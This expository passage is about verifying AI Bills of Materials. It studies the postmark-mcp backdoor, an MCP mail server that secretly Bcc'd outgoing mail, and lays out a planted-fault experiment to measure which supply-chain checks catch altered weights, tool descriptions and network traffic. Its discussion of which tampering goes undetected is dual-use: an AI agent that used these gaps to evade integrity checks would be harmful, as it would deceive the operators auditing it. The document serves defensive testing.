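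If the AIBOM had declared the file hash for version 1.0.15, the file from 1.0.16 would not have matched it, and comparing the two files would have revealed the added line. Pinning the version, so that the machine installs only 1.0.15, would have kept the backdoor out. Neither measure helps if the supplier had already moved to 1.0.16 when it wrote the AIBOM, because the malicious file would then be the declared one. In that case, the retailer can look up the version in a public database. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record published on 26 September, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

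The lookup depends on the AIBOM having the right version number, but the package's own files gave wrong ones. The package file that Snyk reproduces from version 1.0.18 lists the version as 1.0.14, and the server reports its version to clients as 1.0.0. A scanner that used either number would have recorded a version from before the backdoor.

The same code shows how much coverage matters. The server makes a test call to Postmark when it starts, so the mail API appears in the traffic even if the agent never sends a message. The Bcc line is only in the ordinary sending tool, not in the second tool, which sends mail based on templates. The ordinary sending tool can also download attachments from any web address it receives. A server with this feature will contact hosts that no supplier could list in advance, so the AIBOM should declare the feature itself.

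Nobody knows how much mail the developer collected. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, which it calls a guess, by assuming 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, and 10 to 50 messages a day from each organisation. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, some presumably of the harmless versions. According to Snyk's timeline, the package first appeared on 15 September and was gone from npm by 25 September, although installed copies kept running.

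Koi and Postmark both advise former users to search their email logs, and a tester can do the same before trouble starts. After sending a message from a test account, the tester has to compare the recipients the agent asked for with those in the mail service's own log. Reading the message that arrives is not enough, because the other recipients cannot see a blind copy.

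## Planting known faults to measure how much the checks catch

The postmark-mcp backdoor would have passed a comparison of network destinations and probably a comparison of tool definitions. A tester could have found this out in advance by adding a similar line to a copy of the mail server and running both checks. A planted fault is a deliberate change like this, made to see whether a check reports it.

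Without planted faults, a clean result is hard to interpret. If all six of the support agent's files match, either nobody has altered them, or a bug may be making the script compare the declared hashes with themselves. The test report looks the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to alter a file and see whether the script reports a mismatch.

The altered copies used to test a signature verifier are planted faults for a single check. Running every check against every planted fault also shows which checks catch the same faults and which faults they all miss.

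### Running the experiment

The experiment needs two people: a planter, who makes the changes, and a tester, who runs the checks. They work on a copy of the support agent and begin by correcting any problems that the checks have already found. They then follow these steps:

1. Confirm that the copy passes all the checks, and save a snapshot of it.
2. Draw up a random order of runs, some with one fault each and some with no change.
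3. Before each run, restore the snapshot and plant the fault, if there is one.
4. Have the tester run every check without knowing what changed, and record what each check reports.
5. After the last run, compare these records with the list of faults.

Each run has at most one fault, because an alarm after two faults could be due to either. Restoring the snapshot keeps traces of one fault from setting off an alarm in the next run.

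Hiding the faults from the tester matters most for checks that rely on human judgement, because someone who knows that a tool description has changed will read it more carefully than usual. Whoever plants the faults can also give the tester a hash of the run list at the start, so the tester can later verify that nobody edited the list to improve the score.

The runs on the unchanged system measure false alarms. Even a sound check can raise one, for example when a cloud service moves to a new host name.

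An alarm counts as a catch only if it identifies the planted change. Suppose the planter edits the chat template and accidentally breaks its syntax. The agent crashes, and the tester reports four missing network destinations. That report describes an effect of the crash, but no check has detected the edited template. The planter also has to confirm that each fault takes effect. If an altered adapter is in a folder that the serving process never reads, the tester is right to report nothing.

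### Nine faults and five checks

The table below shows the expected results for the support agent if every check works. It assumes the supplier signed the three model files, the tokenizer and the chat template as one package and the adapter as another, and logged both signatures. It also assumes the AIBOM has a hash for each tool definition.

| Planted fault | File hashes | Signatures | Log entry | Tool definitions | Traffic | Checks that catch it |
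|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte altered in a weight file | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Adapter swapped for June's version, with June's signature and log entry | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Line added to the chat template | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Model package re-signed and logged by another identity | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Log entry swapped for an unrelated one | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
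| Tool added to the ticket server | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Sentence added to a tool's description | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Ticket server contacts a new host | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| False statement about the adapter's training data | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Each of the five checks catches at least one fault that the others miss, so the retailer cannot drop any of them without losing coverage. The file hash and signature checks both catch the same two faults, but this overlap gives less protection than it seems to, because signature verification also hashes the deployed files. Both checks will miss the faults if a tester hashes the wrong copy or an intruder controls the machine that does the hashing.

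Several entries depend on how the test is set up. A tester who compares only tool names will miss the changed description, and a version of cosign with CVE-2026-22703 can miss the unrelated log entry. The traffic entry is a probability that depends on how often the fault occurs. If the planter makes the ticket server contact the new host in 1% of conversations, a test with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of recording it (1 − 0.99^100). The planter should therefore repeat this fault at several frequencies.

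Two of the faults need care. Re-signing the model package leaves a permanent entry if the planter uses a public log, so the planter should sign with an account used only for tests. Planting the false statement about training data requires the supplier's help, because if the retailer edited the AIBOM itself, the supplier's signature would no longer be valid and the signature check would fail. The experiment would then measure how well the check detects tampering, not whether it detects a false statement. If the supplier signs the AIBOM with the false statement in it, all five checks pass.

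If the postmark-mcp line were added as a tenth fault, the checks would miss it too, because the six declared file hashes do not cover the mail server's program. Unlike the false statement about training data, this gap can be fixed. The supplier adds a hash for each tool server's package to the AIBOM, and the person planting the faults tries this one again.

Once the results for single faults are stable, the planter can also try to hide the faults, for example by swapping the adapter and then changing its hash in the AIBOM to match.

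### What 20 catches out of 20 prove

Suppose the planter makes 20 changes and the checks catch all of them. The formula behind the rule of three, with faults in place of conversations, gives the highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A perfect score on 20 faults is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing one fault in seven.

| Faults caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
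|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 19 of 20 | 22% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The same limits apply to false alarms, so 20 unchanged runs without an alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. A single overall score can also mislead, because each check is tested with only some of the faults. If the 20 faults test four checks with five faults each, the limit for each check is 45%.

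The calculation treats the faults as independent, but 20 altered bytes in one weight file are close to a single test. A script will catch either all 20 or none, depending on whether it hashes that file. Testers learn more by changing different files, on different days and under different accounts.

The choice of faults also affects the score. Planting each fault in the table once should give eight catches out of nine, or 89%. Planting ten more altered weight files would raise this to 18 out of 19, or 95%, although the checks would be no better. A report should therefore give the result for each kind of fault separately.

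The limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. Nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, and an attacker who knows the checks will choose something they miss.

### Published tests on altered files and training data

Four recent papers evaluate AIBOM tools. In each, the tool's developers ran the evaluation, and nobody else appears to have published a replication.

The clearest examples of planted faults are in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The team first designed a detailed AIBOM format and tried it on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the format's questions were about information that the publishers had not released or that nobody could verify. The team then built AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), which focuses on what a program can test using the model itself.

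One test of AIRS used a 4-bit version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The loader was supposed to accept a file only if its format could not run code and its hash matched. It accepted a genuine weight file, blocked a file in an unsafe format, and rejected a weight file with one altered byte.

Two catches out of two are consistent with a miss rate of up to 78%, and testing one genuine file gives almost no evidence about false alarms. But repeating the same hash comparison would add little, because it should give the same answer each time. The test does show that the loader refuses a bad file instead of only logging a warning. It covers the first of the nine faults in the table, but AIRS does not examine tools, agents or network traffic.

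*AIBoMGen*, the prototype from Ghent University that records hashes during training, makes a broader claim in its abstract, that it reliably detects unauthorized changes to all artifacts. The security evaluation discusses five classes of threat and the platform's defences, but it does not report a detection rate or how many changes the team planted or caught.

The paper does measure how long it takes to produce an AIBOM. The average was between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231, so the overhead fell from 3% of training time to less than 0.2% as training got longer. The longer runs made more passes over the data, but the files stayed the same size, so these figures do not carry over to a model with billions of weights.

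None of the five checks catches the false statement about training data, but the platform's design could prevent it. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the dataset and the result, and signs the record. A supplier therefore cannot train on one file and declare another, as long as the operator is honest and nobody has broken into the platform.

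The platform would still miss a poisoned dataset in a valid format, and it cannot detect private mail in a file labelled "support conversations". It also handles only certain classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow library, so it could not have trained the support agent's adapter. The team calls it a proof of concept that is not for production use. Vandendriessche (2025) released the code and describes it as part of a master's dissertation.

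AIRS tackles the same problem from outside by testing whether a model has already seen particular texts. Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts from their training data, so the probe scores each text by the probability the model gives it. In a test with 30 items, a contaminated text scored higher than a clean one 64.6% of the time, compared with 51.2% in a control test and the 50% expected from guessing.

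With a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean texts, the probe caught half of the contaminated ones. But in the control test, where there was nothing to find, it flagged 26.7% instead of the expected rate of about 5%. Thirty items are evidently too few for a stable result. The team also tested the model OLMo-7B-Instruct on datasets they classed as inside or outside its training data, and the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. They recommend using the probe to decide what to investigate, not to accept or reject a model.

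### Published tests of the list itself

A validator can find every format error in an AIBOM without examining the system that the AIBOM describes. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that their validator detected 100% of the errors in a test on 25 synthetic and real AIBOM files. These errors included missing hashes, invalid timestamps and incorrect component types.

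The validator printed in the paper checks that each hash entry names an algorithm and has a value, but it accepts any text as the value and never opens the model file. It would catch none of the nine faults in the table, because they all leave the AIBOM's format intact. The paper does not give the number of files, out of 25, that contained errors. Even if all of them did, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, and there would be no correct files to test for false alarms.

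Other parts of the study come closer to testing a running system. The team used AIBOMs to rebuild software environments at four trusted research environments, which are secure sites for analysing sensitive data, and reported a 98.7% match. This tests whether an AIBOM contains enough information to reproduce an environment, but not whether an existing system contains anything the AIBOM doesn't list. It is unclear how realistic the conditions were, because the methods section describes a simulated environment while the evaluation mentions sites in Britain's National Health Service.

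The team also checked the listed software against databases of known vulnerabilities. Across 17 workflows, they found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities they should have found, and 96.2% of their matches were correct. They attribute the misses mainly to undocumented dependencies and ambiguous version numbers. Undocumented dependencies are undeclared items, so this result gives some idea of the harm an incomplete list can do.

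The same four researchers defined a better measure in a paper from March 2026. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, proposed recording every module and shared library that a program loads as it runs. If *G* is that set and *S* is the set of components on the list, then

capture rate = |*S* ∩ *G*| ÷ |*G*|

miss rate = |*G* \ *S*| ÷ |*G*|

false entries = |*S* \ *G*| ÷ |*S*|.

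Suppose a program loads 200 libraries and the list has 190 entries, of which 180 are among those 200. The capture rate is 90%, the miss rate is 10%, and 5.3% of the entries are false. An entry counts as false here even if the library is installed but the program did not need it in that run, so the tester should check the disk before calling the entry wrong.

This method tests a bill of materials against a running system, but the paper has no table of the resulting rates. Its main figure, 98.6%, measures how closely repeated jobs reproduced the original outputs, software environment and vulnerability findings. Switching off the component that inspects the environment before a job raised the miss rate by "14%", but the paper doesn't give the starting rate, so the size of that effect is unclear. The paper also describes changing the versions of statistical packages between runs, which is a planted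 fault, but doesn't report how many of these changes were detected.

"Agentic" in the title refers to the programs that produce the list. The benchmark used three ordinary data-analysis workloads, none of which involved a language model that calls tools. The paper's limitations section mentions five workloads and does not explain the difference.

No published experiment appears to have planted faults in the files, signatures, tools and network traffic of a single running AI system. A retailer that runs this experiment on its own agent will therefore have no published detection rates to compare with its results.

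### Errors in the tester's own inventory

To find undeclared software, the tester runs a generator, a program that scans a system and produces an SBOM. If the generator lists a component that isn't there, the tester may accuse an honest supplier of leaving it out. If it misses an undeclared component, the omission goes unnoticed.

In the March paper, a direct scan of a project found a vulnerability in version 2.7.1 of torch, a machine-learning library, but a scan of the project's SBOM found none. The researchers explain that the two scans examined different sets of packages. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) notes that most evaluations of bill-of-materials generators report problems with accuracy.

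A generator's package list depends heavily on whether the project has a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the package manager selected. *Mind the Gap* (2026) ran three popular generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects. Their lists differed substantially, and without a lockfile the differences grew or the list came out empty. None ever filled in the supplier's name.

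*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) does not contradict this, although it found that Syft and Trivy were fully accurate when they had lockfiles. The study also took the correct answers from the lockfiles, so it shows that the tools read these files correctly, not that the files describe what is installed. If somebody copies a library onto the retailer's machine by hand, the lockfile will not list it, and a generator that relies on the lockfile will miss it.

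A bill of materials that lists more components isn't necessarily more accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tested four generators against dependency lists that the researchers built with each programming language's own tools. GitHub's generator listed more components than Microsoft's for Python and Java, but Microsoft's found more of the real components and included fewer false ones.

Agreement between tools is also hard to interpret. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that cdxgen and GitHub's command-line generator had only 32.83% consistency on Python packages, although both did well on a Python dataset with known answers. The study suggests that this is partly because the rule for how many indirect dependencies to include is unclear. Tools that follow different rules can disagree, so the tester should apply the supplier's rule before counting undeclared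 items.

Attackers can exploit these weaknesses. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites work on parser confusion attacks, in which crafted package metadata leads a generator to write a false list. A tester who suspects an intruder should not rely on metadata alone.

Generators for AI-specific fields have been tested less, and the available studies mostly measure whether a field is filled in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* examined 97,940 AIBOMs that the OWASP generator made from Hugging Face repositories. The basic required fields were always present, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often weak or missing. Because filling in a field raises the completeness score, a supplier could score higher by making a false statement about training data than by leaving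 the field blank.

People also have to fill in much of the list themselves. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a multinational software company in which automated collection filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models.

*AIGen* (2026) assessed, on a small scale, whether the content of an AIBOM was correct. The tool uses a language model to write parts of the AIBOM, and its developers rated 124 fields from eight open-source projects. They judged 59% to be error-free and 32% to have only minor omissions. The remaining fields, about 11, had substantial gaps or factual errors. A tester who used such an AIBOM as the reference would carry those errors into every comparison.

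Planted faults can measure a generator's accuracy too. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) proposes test cases based on real software whose components are known in advance. The retailer's tester can similarly add known packages to the copy of the support agent: one through the package manager, one by copying its files into a folder, and one that the program downloads only when it runs. A generator that lists only the first is still useful for packages installed that way, but the tester then has to search the folders and trace the running process to find the others.
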